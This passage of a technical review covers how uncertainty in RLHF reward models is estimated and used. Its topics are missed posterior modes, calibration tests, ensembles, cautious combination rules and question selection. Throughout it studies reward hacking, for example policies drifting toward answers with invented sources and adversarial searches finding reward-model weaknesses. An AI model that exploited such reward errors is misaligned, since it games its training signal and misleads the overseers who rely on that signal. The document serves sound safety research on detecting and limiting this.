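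Calibration also depends on which model produced the outputs. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examined process reward models, which estimate from a partial solution how likely a model is to finish the problem correctly. They tended to overestimate weaker models' chances, and calibrating them for the specific model largely removed the bias. An optimized policy also differs from the model that wrote the original answers, so calibration needs to be tested separately on its outputs.

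### Searching for disagreements and labeling them

If the disagreement region is small, a random sample of outputs may miss it, and it is more efficient to search. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to find responses that one reward model likes and another dislikes. With R₁ as the model under test and R₂ as the second model, the search policy maximizes

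R₁(x, y) − λ·R₂(x, y)

as long as R₁ exceeds the average reward of ordinary responses to the prompt. Setting λ above 1 makes a low score from R₂ count more than a high score from R₁. This steers the search away from responses that both models like to different degrees.

In one experiment, the two models differed only in the order of their training data, and a larger reward model stood in for human judgment. For at least 99% of prompts, the search found a response that R₁ wrongly preferred to an ordinary one. Simply optimizing a policy against R₁ for too long did so for about 8%. The researchers then tested three leading reward models and had people judge the pairs:

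| Reward model | Successful attacks, judged by people | A weakness that the search found |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | gibberish inside a long text |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | missing punctuation |

The experiment also shows that testing on ordinary outputs can be misleading. On those outputs, the disagreement between the two reward models had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.05), but on the responses that the search found, the correlation was −0.70.

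A disagreement alone doesn't prove that the sampler missed a mode, because the sampler may already report high uncertainty for the response, in which case the penalty can work. To check, developers should divide the gap between the second model's reward and the sampler's mean by the reported standard deviation. For the unusual response, this gives 8/0.2, or 40 standard deviations, so the sampler clearly hasn't accounted for the alternative.

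It also isn't clear in advance which model is right. Bukharin and colleagues added around 1,000 of their pairs to the training data and assumed that the response they had found was always the worse one. This saved the cost of labels, and policies could train two to three times as long before their results deteriorated. But for a reward posterior, the assumption could replace one error with another, for example if the second model gives low rewards to every long list of sources, including genuine ones. Asking people to judge the pairs avoids this. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes an earlier system that generated hypothetical behavior and asked the user to assign rewards to it before training an agent.

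A few labels can be enough to tell two modes apart. Under mode 1, people should prefer the unusual response to the familiar one 88% of the time, and under mode 2, only 0.2% of the time. If one person prefers the familiar response, the weight of mode 1 falls from 80% to 32%, and a second such answer lowers it to 5%. However, the judges have to be reliable. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a large language model acting as judge confirmed only 24% of the successes, while people confirmed 83%.

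The search takes about twice as much computation as ordinary RLHF training, judging from the threefold total that Bukharin and colleagues report for two rounds of search and retraining. It also can't find a response that both models score too highly, so the second model should be as independent of the first as possible, ideally with different pretraining.

### Interval coverage in trials with a known reward

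The most complete check is to run the whole process with a reward function the developers have chosen, called the gold reward. They use it to generate comparisons, fit the posterior, and optimize a policy. They then measure coverage, which is how often the stated interval contains the gold reward. A 90% interval should contain it about 90% of the time, including after optimization.

Suppose that the gold reward matches mode 2 and the sampler is stuck in mode 1. For the unusual response, the 90% interval runs from about 2.7 to 3.3, while the gold reward is −5. If the intervals for the familiar response are accurate, overall coverage depends on the share of unusual outputs:

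| Stage | Unusual outputs | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 1% | 89% |
| After training with a moderate drift penalty | 31% | 62% |
| After training with a weak drift penalty | 99% | 1% |

A test before optimization would show almost nothing. The full posterior's interval, from about −5.1 to 3.3, contains the gold reward at every stage.

The gold reward and the reward model must use the same scale, or coverage is meaningless. Brown and Niekum knew the true scores in Breakout but not how they corresponded to the learned rewards, so they could only compare policies with one another. One policy never released the ball and scored 0 points. Its mean predicted return was 6,256, far above any policy that played properly, but its 5th percentile was −135, the lowest of all. The posterior was wide enough to expose this exploit. In some other games, the posterior was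 less useful for ranking policies, and Brown and Niekum suspected that the frozen features were overfitted.

*POETS* (2026), which trains an ensemble of policies that implicitly represent reward functions, uses a related test on molecular design. It measures the correlation, across generated molecules, between the ensemble's variance and its squared error relative to a known scoring function. Even perfectly calibrated Gaussian uncertainty gives a correlation of at most 0.58 (1/√3), because individual errors are random. A high correlation also doesn't rule out overconfidence, since dividing every variance by 100 leaves the correlation unchanged. It is better to also compute the average ratio of squared error to variance, which should be near 1. For the unusual response, the ratio is 64/0.04, or 1,600.

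In some tasks, the true reward is known during real training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model with a judge that estimates whether an answer is correct, and checked all 25,600 answers in each run against an answer key. The judge's expected calibration error was 0.074, about half that of a standard judge built on the same model, and the average reward it gave never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. Calibration can therefore survive optimization, at least when answers are either right or wrong.

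Another option is conformal prediction, which widens the intervals until they contain the right share of labeled examples. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) applies this to rewards, but its coverage guarantee requires new outputs to be statistically interchangeable with the labeled ones. A stronger guarantee of coverage on particular kinds of outputs also assumes that the reward distribution has a single peak. *Range-GRPO* (2026) points out that policy updates can break the first requirement, and gives more weight to labeled examples that resemble the current policy's outputs. But if none of the labeled examples contains invented sources, reweighting them cannot correct the intervals for outputs that do.

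A single rehearsal can also mislead, because the stuck sampler passes if the gold reward happens to match mode 1. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns that comparing a posterior that has several modes with one true value cannot validate the sampler, and recommends simulation-based calibration instead. This method runs many trials, each of which draws a new true reward function from the prior, simulates the comparisons and runs the sampler. The sampler passes if the true value's rank among the draws is uniformly distributed across trials, as it is when the sampler is exact (*Approximate posterior recalibration*, 2026). Suppose the true reward function resembles mode 2 in 20 of 100 trials, and the sampler returns 99 draws each time, all from mode 1. The true reward of the unusual response will then be below every draw in about 20 trials, whereas an exact sampler would average one.

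The result of simulation-based calibration depends on the quantity tested. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) find the likelihood of the data especially useful because it exposes errors that tests of the parameters alone can miss. But two modes that fit the data equally well have nearly the same likelihood, so the reward of an optimized output is a better choice for detecting that one of them is missing.

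Reward functions drawn from the prior may look nothing like those that fit the real comparisons. *Posterior SBC* (2025) therefore draws the true values from the posterior for the observed data. This makes the test more relevant, but a sampler stuck in mode 1 would draw all the true values from that mode, and it would pass if it then started every new run near the same solution. Both versions of the test require many repetitions, so for a large reward model they are practical only for the last layer or a smaller substitute.

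### Telling a missed mode from other causes

Intervals can be too narrow for reasons unrelated to the sampler. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) describes a test that helps to separate the causes by running the sampler on rewards and labels simulated from the assumed model. The model's assumptions are then correct by construction, so any remaining error comes from the sampling.

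| Cause of false confidence | Intervals on data simulated from the model | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Missed mode | too narrow | better sampling of the same posterior |
| Model class excludes the true reward | correct | other features or a more flexible model |
| Biased labels | correct | more reliable labels |
| Wrong noise model | correct | a different likelihood |

To test whether the model class is the problem, developers can add the labeled disagreements to the training data and retrain the same type of model. If the retrained model still can't give the unusual response a low reward, its features probably don't distinguish genuine sources from invented ones. If it can, developers can remove the added labels and check whether the new solution fits the original comparisons and the prior as well as the old one does. If the two fit about equally well and a chain started at the new solution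 stays there, the sampler has missed a mode. If the new solution fits far worse, as in the alanine dipeptide experiment, even a perfect sampler would rarely have visited it, and the problem is more likely to be in the original labels or the likelihood.

Biased labels are harder to detect. If the annotators never open the sources, they will reward invented ones, and every mode of the posterior will reward them too. Chains from all starting points will agree, and held-out calibration will look excellent because the held-out labels have the same bias. Searching for disagreements won't help if the same annotators label the results. Developers need a sample of labels from people who have the time and expertise to check the sources.

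A wrong noise model, by contrast, often shows up on ordinary comparisons. Suppose annotators choose at random a fifth of the time, so that even a far better answer wins only 90% of its comparisons. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that A beats C 98.8% of the time, but the true figure can't exceed 90%. Asking several people about the same pairs exposes the error. Labels can also discard information about noise if they leave out the annotator's confidence. Hahami and colleagues point out that standard training treats a preference held with 51% confidence like one held with 99%, which worsens calibration. They suggest recording the confidence and training with a score that uses it, such as the squared difference between the predicted and stated probabilities.

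## Optimizing a policy against the sampled uncertainty

Policy optimization needs a single reward for each output, so developers have to combine the rewards from all their posterior samples. Several cautious rules for combining them have reduced reward hacking in experiments. But none of these rules can respond to a disagreement that is missing from the samples, and it is unclear from the experiments how much finding more modes would help.

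### Four rules for combining samples

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. If K samples give a response the rewards r₁ to r_K, the rules are

mean: R = (1/K) Σᵢ rᵢ

worst case: R = minᵢ rᵢ

variance penalty: R = mean − λ · variance

Optimizing the mean reward isn't conservative, because a few low rewards may not outweigh many inflated ones. Optimizing the lowest sampled reward needs no tuning and works as long as at least one sample doesn't inflate the response's reward. The strength of the variance penalty depends on λ.

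Hahami and colleagues derive a fourth rule, the entropic risk measure, that links the other three. Suppose an adversary can change the probabilities of the sampled rewards to make the response look bad, but has to pay for departing from the posterior. With p as the posterior, Q as the adversary's distribution and c as the price, the cautious reward is

R = min over Q of { average of r under Q + c · KL(Q ‖ p) }

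The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward by exp(−r/c), which favors low rewards, and rescales the result:

Q(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/c) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(−r/c) under p

Then log(Q/p) equals −r/c − log Z. Substituting this into the KL term cancels the average reward and leaves

R = −c · log Z = −c · log( (1/K) Σᵢ exp(−rᵢ/c) )

When c is very large, the adversary can barely change the probabilities, so the rule returns roughly the mean. When c is close to zero, the adversary puts nearly all the probability on the lowest reward, which gives roughly the worst case. If the rewards are Gaussian, the formula becomes the mean minus λ times the variance, which is a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2c). Hahami and colleagues set c equal to the strength of the drift penalty, but note that the two could differ.

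In the research assistant example, suppose that eight of ten samples come from mode 1 and two from mode 2. With λ = 0.5 and c = 1, typical results are:

| Rule | Unusual response, samples split eight to two | Unusual response, all ten from mode 1 | Familiar response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Worst case | −5.1 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Variance penalty | −3.7 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Entropic | −3.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

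With the split samples, every rule except the mean rejects the response with forty invented sources. With all ten samples from mode 1, every rule scores that response about 3 and accepts it. The adversary changes the weights by multiplying existing probabilities, so it can raise mode 2 from 20% to 99.9% but can't raise it from zero when mode 2 has no samples. The worst case and the entropic rule never go below the lowest sampled reward, so no setting of c would make them reject the response. The variance penalty would reject it only with λ above 67, compared with 0.04 for the split samples.

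The rules also treat a rare mode differently. If only one of fifty samples comes from mode 2, the variance penalty still gives the unusual response 2.2, while the entropic rule gives it −1.1. The variance doesn't show whether the outlying sample is much lower or much higher than the rest. For small c, the variance penalty is instead too harsh. With the eight-to-two split and λ = 1/(2c), the penalized reward falls below the lowest sampled reward when c is less than about 0.8, which no reweighting of the samples could justify.

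Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, because a few members are too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. With five members, even the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. They also take the formula's success in experiments as a sign that the rewards in practical ensembles form a fairly symmetric single peak. But five reward models fine-tuned from one checkpoint might show a single peak only because they all ended up in the same basin.

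The penalty for uncertainty comes from the added aim of guarding against errors in the reward, not from the posterior itself. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version of the formula, without an adversary, in which uncertainty raises the reward. With the split samples, that version would give the unusual response a reward of 2.8.

All of these rules also need the reward models to share a zero point, which comparisons don't determine. Without one, as *Helping or Herding?* points out, the minimum and median are meaningless, and the variance is distorted too.

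### Ensembles tested against a gold reward

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules using a gold reward model with seven billion parameters in place of human judgment. They generated two responses to each of 46,000 prompts with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and used the gold model to label the better one. In one version of the experiment, they reversed 25% of these labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They then trained five small reward models on the same comparisons. These models differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data, so they formed a fine-tuning-seed ensemble.

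Best-of-n sampling used up to 12,500 candidates per prompt. With clean labels, the ensembles improved the final gold-model score by up to about 30% over a single reward model. With noisy labels, the improvement was up to about 75%. Scoring candidates by the ensemble's worst-case reward or with a variance penalty showed no overoptimization, as the gold reward did not start to fall as n increased. Scoring by the ensemble mean did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

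Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Without a drift penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a drift penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model and noisy labels, stopping it required a penalty of 0.2, and performance dropped considerably.

These results show that cautious rules can help even when all the members share a checkpoint. However, the reversed labels were random, and ensembles are good at removing errors that differ between members. Real annotators also make consistent errors, which all the members would learn. The experiment also didn't test whether the five reward models were in different basins, so it doesn't show that the gains came from additional modes.

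### Fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds

*Helping or Herding?* used human comparisons and varied the pretraining as well. It pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to three billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Each ensemble combined five of these reward models, which either all came from the same pretrained network or each came from a different one.

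All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For the largest models on Reddit summarization, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. When one model chose the best answer, others from the same pretrained network also tended to overrate it, while those from different networks gave it a clearly lower reward.

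The researchers then used best-of-n to choose summaries and measured how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the unoptimized policy. With the largest reward models and the mean rule, the results were:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Fine-tuning-seed ensemble | 87.3% |
| Pretraining-seed ensemble | 90% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it could have shared their errors. Ratings from a separate language model that was not trained on those comparisons confirmed the advantage of ensembles with different pretraining seeds on summaries. On a dialogue task, its ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble in best-of-n, though both beat single reward models.

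In reinforcement learning, the gold reward, as measured by the larger reward model, eventually fell in many runs with fine-tuning-seed ensembles. With pretraining-seed ensembles, it fell only with the smallest reward models. The separate language model detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did. An evaluator trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble can therefore make an optimized policy look better than it is.

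Cautious rules helped less here than in the experiments by Coste and colleagues. The mean usually matched or nearly matched the best rule, and the worst-case rule generally did worse. Hahami and colleagues explain that the worst-case rule uses only the lowest reward, which works poorly when the ensemble is small or its members make similar errors.

### Whether the gap shows the value of more modes

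Each pretraining run started from different weights and used a different sample of text, so the resulting networks had learned different features. The 2.7-point gap between the two kinds of ensemble may reflect those differences, so it doesn't establish that sampling more modes of a reward posterior makes it safer to optimize. Developers who build a posterior around one checkpoint usually keep the parameters close to it, so better sampling wouldn't add those features. The five runs could count as reaching different modes of a posterior that covered every weight in the network and treated pretraining as part of the inference. However, nobody samples such a posterior for a large model.

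The win rates also come from the mean rule, which doesn't penalize disagreement. Averaging improves a reward whenever the members' errors differ, even if all the members are in the same basin. The gap in win rates is therefore good evidence that pretraining seeds make errors less alike, but weak evidence about the number of modes.

The remaining failures suggest that a few more modes would not solve the problem. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against a pretraining-seed ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. The summaries doubled in length, although the ones people had preferred were only slightly longer. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, the policy learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers. The members of each ensemble all scored these changes as improvements.

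Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so biased labels probably didn't cause the first failure. A reward function that is indifferent to lists should fit the comparisons about as well, so the true posterior may well contain one. If it does, five separate pretraining runs did not give that function enough influence to stop the policy. *Helping or Herding?* suggests that reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. Afrin and Shihab also note that using different seeds or models doesn't guarantee different errors on the outputs that optimization reaches.

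### A penalty from one mode

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* provides the best evidence that a posterior with one mode can be useful. It applied the Laplace approximation to the LoRA adapter weights of a reward model with 70 million parameters. The setup otherwise resembled that of Coste and colleagues, with the same gold model and up to 12,500 candidates for each of 1,000 prompts.

To get the uncertainty of a response, they treated the reward as a linear function of the adapter weights near the solution. If g is the gradient of the reward with respect to those weights, and Σ is the covariance of the Gaussian around the solution, then

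variance of the reward = gᵀ Σ g

The variance is large when the reward depends on directions in weight space that the comparisons hardly constrain. A single basin can contain such directions, and the weight on the number of invented sources in the earlier last-layer example is one of them.

Without a penalty, the gold reward started to fall at large n. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance gave considerably better results, and the penalty grew as optimization moved further from the original policy. One mode therefore captured some of the relevant uncertainty. The paper states in its conclusion that the method also works in reinforcement learning, but its results section covers only best-of-n.

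Ensembles without Laplace penalties also beat the single reward model by a wide margin, and combining the two methods improved the results further. It would be natural to conclude that the combination adds between-mode variance to within-mode variance, but it doesn't. The researchers treated the n members as independent and used

variance of the ensemble's mean = (1/n²) Σᵢ Λᵢ

where Λᵢ is the variance around member i. The differences between the members' predictions don't appear in this formula. With ten members split eight to two in the research assistant example, the mean is 1.4 and the variance is 0.04/10, or 0.004, instead of 10.28. A penalty of one standard deviation then lowers the reward of the unusual response by only 0.06, and the policy accepts it. The ensemble's extra benefit in this experiment came from averaging the rewards, since disagreement between members carried no penalty.

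### What a larger ensemble converges to

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove what happens as an ensemble grows. Suppose that a training procedure produces reward functions r₁, r₂ and so on, independently and with bounded rewards. Let r̄ be the average reward function that the procedure would produce over infinitely many runs, and let Rₙ be the mean of the first n. If a policy is optimal for Rₙ with a given drift penalty, then its expected gold reward converges:

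gold reward of the policy for Rₙ → gold reward of the policy for r̄

The expected difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. As the ensemble grows, the policy optimized against it converges to the optimal policy for r̄. This is the best possible policy if r̄ equals the gold reward, but the convergence is just as reliable if r̄ is biased.

In the research assistant example, a sampler stuck in mode 1 gives the unusual response an average reward r̄ of 3. With a drift penalty of c = 0.5, the share of unusual responses starts at 1% and converges to about 36%. With draws from the full posterior, r̄ is 1.4 and the share converges to about 2%. More draws don't move either share toward zero, because the theorem concerns the mean rule and both averages favor the unusual response.

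The proof compares policies by how far apart their reward functions are on the original policy's outputs. In the worst case, it multiplies this distance by a constant of

exp(2·r_max / c) / c

where r_max is the largest absolute reward. With rewards up to 5 and c = 0.5, the constant is nearly a billion. The 1/√n rate is therefore little comfort when the drift penalty is weak, since a small average error on ordinary outputs may hide a large error on rare ones.

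The same paper shows that the damage from an error in the reward grows exponentially with the size of the error divided by c. If mode 2 is correct, mode 1 overrates the unusual response by 8. Optimizing for mode 1 then inflates the odds of the unusual response, relative to the ideal policy, by a factor of exp(8/c). This is about 3,000 at c = 1 and about nine million at c = 0.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't test ensembles experimentally, but their theorem agrees with the shared errors in *Helping or Herding?*

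### Giving uncertain rewards less influence

Some newer methods change how much the policy learns from an uncertain reward instead of lowering the reward itself. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* does this for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the policy learns to repeat or avoid that response.

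One inflated reward can distort the whole group. In the paper's example, a good response has a reward of 8 and a rambling one that the reward model misjudges has 20. The group average is 9, so the good response gets an advantage of −0.15 and the rambling one gets +1.66. The proposed method shrinks each advantage by a weight:

weight = signal variance / (signal variance + the response's own uncertainty variance)

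The signal variance is the spread of rewards in the group that remains after subtracting the average uncertainty variance.

Suppose a group in the research assistant example has three familiar responses and one unusual one, and we use the posterior variance as the uncertainty. The stuck sampler gives the unusual response a weight of 0.95, and its advantage falls only from 1.73 to 1.66. With the full posterior, the advantage drops almost to zero. Even then, the policy doesn't learn to avoid the response, because the weight can shrink an advantage but can't make it negative.

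The published experiments measure how well the method identifies reliable rewards, not how it affects a policy. The new method had the smallest errors on all three datasets when each method was tested on the half of the data where its uncertainty was lowest. The paper leaves broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work.

### Penalties that move the problem elsewhere

Removing one flaw from a reward model can lead the policy to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this with a length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a three-billion-parameter model with GRPO against a leading reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens. They ran each setting four times.

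| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate. The chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one also fell from 0.72 to 0.65, so the policy's confidence became less informative. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a test limited to them would not have revealed the damage.

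Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test outputs can reliably distinguish a successful fix from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every output. In their proof, only the reference policy, from which training starts, changes, while the reward model, the fix and the test data stay the same. An evaluator can distinguish the outcomes by comparing policies optimized before and after the fix, if they know the policies' true rewards and track the other features the policies might exploit. The researchers recommend checking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more reference policies. They reviewed 30 published works on reward bias, and none reported enough evidence to show that a fix had succeeded.

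This experiment penalized a known feature rather than uncertainty, but an uncertainty penalty that covers only some of the disagreement regions could have a similar effect. We assumed earlier that the policy can reach ten regions and that a mode is equally likely to overrate or underrate the outputs in each. Under the worst-case rule, the policy can still exploit a region that every sampled mode overrates. The chance that at least one such region exists is 99.9% with one sampled mode, 94% with two, 27% with five and 1% with ten.

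These figures are for modes with independent errors. In that case, adding only a second mode helps little, because the policy usually finds another region to exploit, but ten modes nearly eliminate the problem. Adding modes doesn't remove an error that they all share, as with the lists and the long summaries.

### Penalty size, drift and when to resample

A practitioner has to choose how strongly to penalize uncertainty, how far to let the policy move from the reference policy, and when to stop and collect new comparisons.

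For the variance penalty, Coste and colleagues got their best results in best-of-n with λ = 0.5, though many other values worked well. The formula λ = 1/(2c) can give very different values, such as λ = 50 at their drift penalty of c = 0.01 for reinforcement learning. For the split samples in the research assistant example, the penalized reward would then be about −510, while the exact entropic formula gives about −5. With such a small c, it makes more sense to use the entropic formula or the worst case. Even λ = 50 would be too small for the stuck sampler, which needs a value above 67. Yu and colleagues treat the choice of uncertainty estimate as the central question in designing a cautious rule.

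A limit on drift doesn't depend on the reward samples, so it still offers some protection when they miss a mode. But it also limits how much more often the policy can give good responses. To keep the share of unusual responses below 2% with the stuck sampler, c has to be about 2.8. At that setting, a response with forty genuine sources and the same reward can also no more than double its share. The cautious rules of Coste and colleagues were useful partly because they allowed a much weaker drift penalty.

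The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence between the new policy and the reference. For best-of-n, it is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 8.4 for 12,500 candidates. The same divergence can correspond to different amounts of optimization. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible for a given divergence, while GRPO and two other training methods stayed well below it. A limit that was safe for one method may therefore be too loose for another. Staying close to the reference in an early stage of training doesn't guarantee safety later either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on a fixed dataset can make reward hacking worse once the policy starts learning from its own new outputs.

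Developers can treat growing disagreement among reward models as a sign that it's time to stop optimizing the policy. In *Helping or Herding?*, reward models agreed less and less on how to rank the policy's responses as reinforcement learning continued, especially when the drift penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining. Developers could detect this by regularly scoring outputs with a few reward models from other pretraining runs. A rising penalized reward alone isn't enough reason to continue, because the stuck sampler's scores rise throughout.

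After stopping, developers need new comparisons of the optimized policy's outputs. Rerunning the sampler on the old comparisons from the same starting point would probably lead back to mode 1. If training has raised the share of unusual responses to 31%, about 43% of random pairs of the new outputs contain one familiar and one unusual response, compared with 2% before training. If people keep preferring the familiar response in these pairs, mode 1 no longer fits the data, so even a sampler that explores only one basin has to end up outside mode 1.

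*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of this kind against a gold reward model. Overoptimization decreased with each round, but the gains began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, although it limited how far optimization could go. Restarting likely keeps the new policy from inheriting behaviors that an earlier reward model wrongly scored highly.

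We can choose new comparisons without relying on the sampler's uncertainty. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) chooses where to collect labels by preparing for the worst reward function in an explicitly defined class. This could lead it to collect labels for outputs with invented sources even if the sampler has never visited mode 2, as long as the class includes a reward function that penalizes them.

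### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare one-mode and many-mode sampling of the same reward posterior under policy optimization. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* comes close, but its combined method leaves out the disagreement between members. The paper also cites Zhang et al. (2024), where ensembles of LoRA adapters helped about as much as ensembles of full models in best-of-n, while ensembles of last layers helped only a little. This fits the idea that a last-layer posterior has too few alternatives, but the difference could also arise because changing the adapters changes the features. *RewardUQ* compares methods without optimizing a policy.

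*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) studies reinforcement learning from fixed datasets. It optimizes a policy against a distribution with several peaks that combines all the candidate models, and argues that focusing on the worst model leads to excessive caution. But these models predict how an environment responds to actions, rather than representing different views of what people want.

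A direct test would fix the checkpoint, the comparisons, the prior and the number of draws. It would optimize one group of policies against draws from a single basin, and another against draws from several basins whose reward functions disagree about outputs the policy can reach. Both groups would have the same drift limit and the same rule for combining rewards, and would be evaluated with a gold reward. Repeating the experiment with the mean rule would show how much of any benefit came from averaging and how much from penalizing the additional disagreement.

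## Choosing preference questions and flagging unfamiliar outputs

Developers also use the spread of the reward posterior to decide which comparisons people should label and which outputs they should check. Either step could reveal a missed mode, since anyone who opens the forty sources will find they are invented. But if the sampler's uncertainty determines what people look at, they may never see such a response.

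### Scoring a question by its information gain

The information gain of a question, its expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward, is hard to measure directly because a network has so many parameters. Zhou and Biyik use an equivalent form: learning the answer reduces uncertainty about the parameters by exactly as much as learning the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the answer. The answer has only two possible values, so the second quantity is easy to estimate. Let p be the probability, according to one sampled reward function, that people prefer the first response. Then

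information gain = H( average of p ) − average of H( p )

where the averages run over the posterior draws and H measures the uncertainty of a two-way choice in bits:

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

H is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. The first term of the information gain is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the true reward, because annotators aren't perfectly consistent.

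Leaving out the second term can stop learning. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) tested rules for choosing where an expert should start a demonstration, using a small grid world with a "jail" that the agent could never leave. All actions in the jail are equally good, so the expert's choice there is as unpredictable as possible. A rule that favoured states with unpredictable actions chose the jail every time and learned nothing useful. Rules using information gain found the optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

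For the research assistant, consider a question that asks people to choose between the familiar response and the unusual one with forty invented sources. Mode 1 gives the unusual response an 88% chance of winning, and mode 2 gives it 0.2%. If the errors of the two rewards are independent within each mode, the calculation is:

| | Full posterior | Stuck in mode 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance that the unusual response wins | 70% | 88% |
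| Total uncertainty about the answer, in bits | 0.877 | 0.533 |
| Uncertainty if the reward were known, in bits | 0.428 | 0.529 |
| Information gain, in bits | 0.449 | 0.004 |

The stuck sampler still reports that the answer is uncertain, but attributes nearly all of that uncertainty to inconsistent annotators. When the draws differ only slightly, the information gain is approximately

p(1 − p) · (variance of the reward gap) / (2 ln 2)

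For the stuck sampler, this is 0.105 × 0.05 / 1.39, or about 0.004.

Many ordinary questions would score higher. Suppose two familiar responses differ in tone, and the sampler estimates the gap between their rewards as 0 ± 0.5. Asking which is better has an information gain of about 0.04 bits, ten times that of the question about invented sources. Zhou and Biyik chose 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs. In a pool that large, the question that would expose the error is unlikely to be among the top 60.

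If just one draw in fifty came from mode 2, the missing mode, the question's information gain would rise to about 0.06 bits, and it would rank ahead of the question about tone. Finding a rare mode can therefore improve the choice of questions even when the sampler underweights it. But with so few draws from mode 2, a variance penalty would still accept the unusual response.

### Why the error persists

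Because people never compare the two responses, no label provides evidence against mode 1, and the next round of sampling starts from the same place. The labels they do provide reduce the sampler's uncertainty. With four times as many comparisons of familiar responses, the variance inside mode 1 falls to a quarter, and the information gain of the missing question drops from 0.004 to 0.001 bits.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) give a household example in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. A robot has learned about its owner's wishes from two sources, both of which favor using soap to wash dishes. If every reward function in its distribution also favors soap, the robot doesn't need to ask about it. This spares the owner pointless questions, but Krasheninnikov et al. point out that it causes problems if both sources are wrong. They therefore want the distribution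 to include the true reward function, especially when the robot will act in new surroundings.

Mathematical guarantees can depend on the same assumption. Bajgar and colleagues prove that their method will, after a limited expected number of demonstrations, find a policy that is probably close to optimal, but that probability is calculated from the reward posterior. Suppose we apply this standard to the research assistant and accept at most a 10% chance of losing more than one unit of reward. Under the full posterior, neither response qualifies, because the unusual one has a 20% chance of being worse by 6 and the familiar one has an 80% chance of being worse by 2. Under mode 1 alone, the unusual response is better by 2, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so it qualifies immediately and the questions stop.

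False confidence also makes the sampler slow to learn if someone does ask the question. Suppose that a method describes the gap between the two rewards by a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 0.05, and updates it after each answer. If n people all prefer the familiar response, the most probable gap g satisfies

(2 − g) / 0.05 = n · σ(g)

The left side is the pull of the old belief, and the right side is the pull of the new answers. g reaches zero when n is 80. With the full posterior, one answer reduces the weight of mode 1 from 80% to 32%, and the average gap falls from 0.4 to −3.4. After surprising answers, developers should therefore refit the reward model from several new starting points instead of only updating the old solution.

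### Questions that don't depend on the sampler

Choosing some questions at random avoids the problem because a random choice doesn't use the sampler's uncertainty. But when the responses come from the original policy, only about 2% of random pairs contain one familiar and one unusual response. Sixty random questions would include 1.2 such pairs on average, with a 30% chance of including none.

Responses from the current policy are a better source of questions. In the earlier example, training raised the share of mixed pairs to 43%, so 60 questions include about 26 of them. Optimization therefore makes the error easier to find, as long as people keep labeling new outputs. Random pairs from the original comparisons would not help, because none of those answers contains invented sources.

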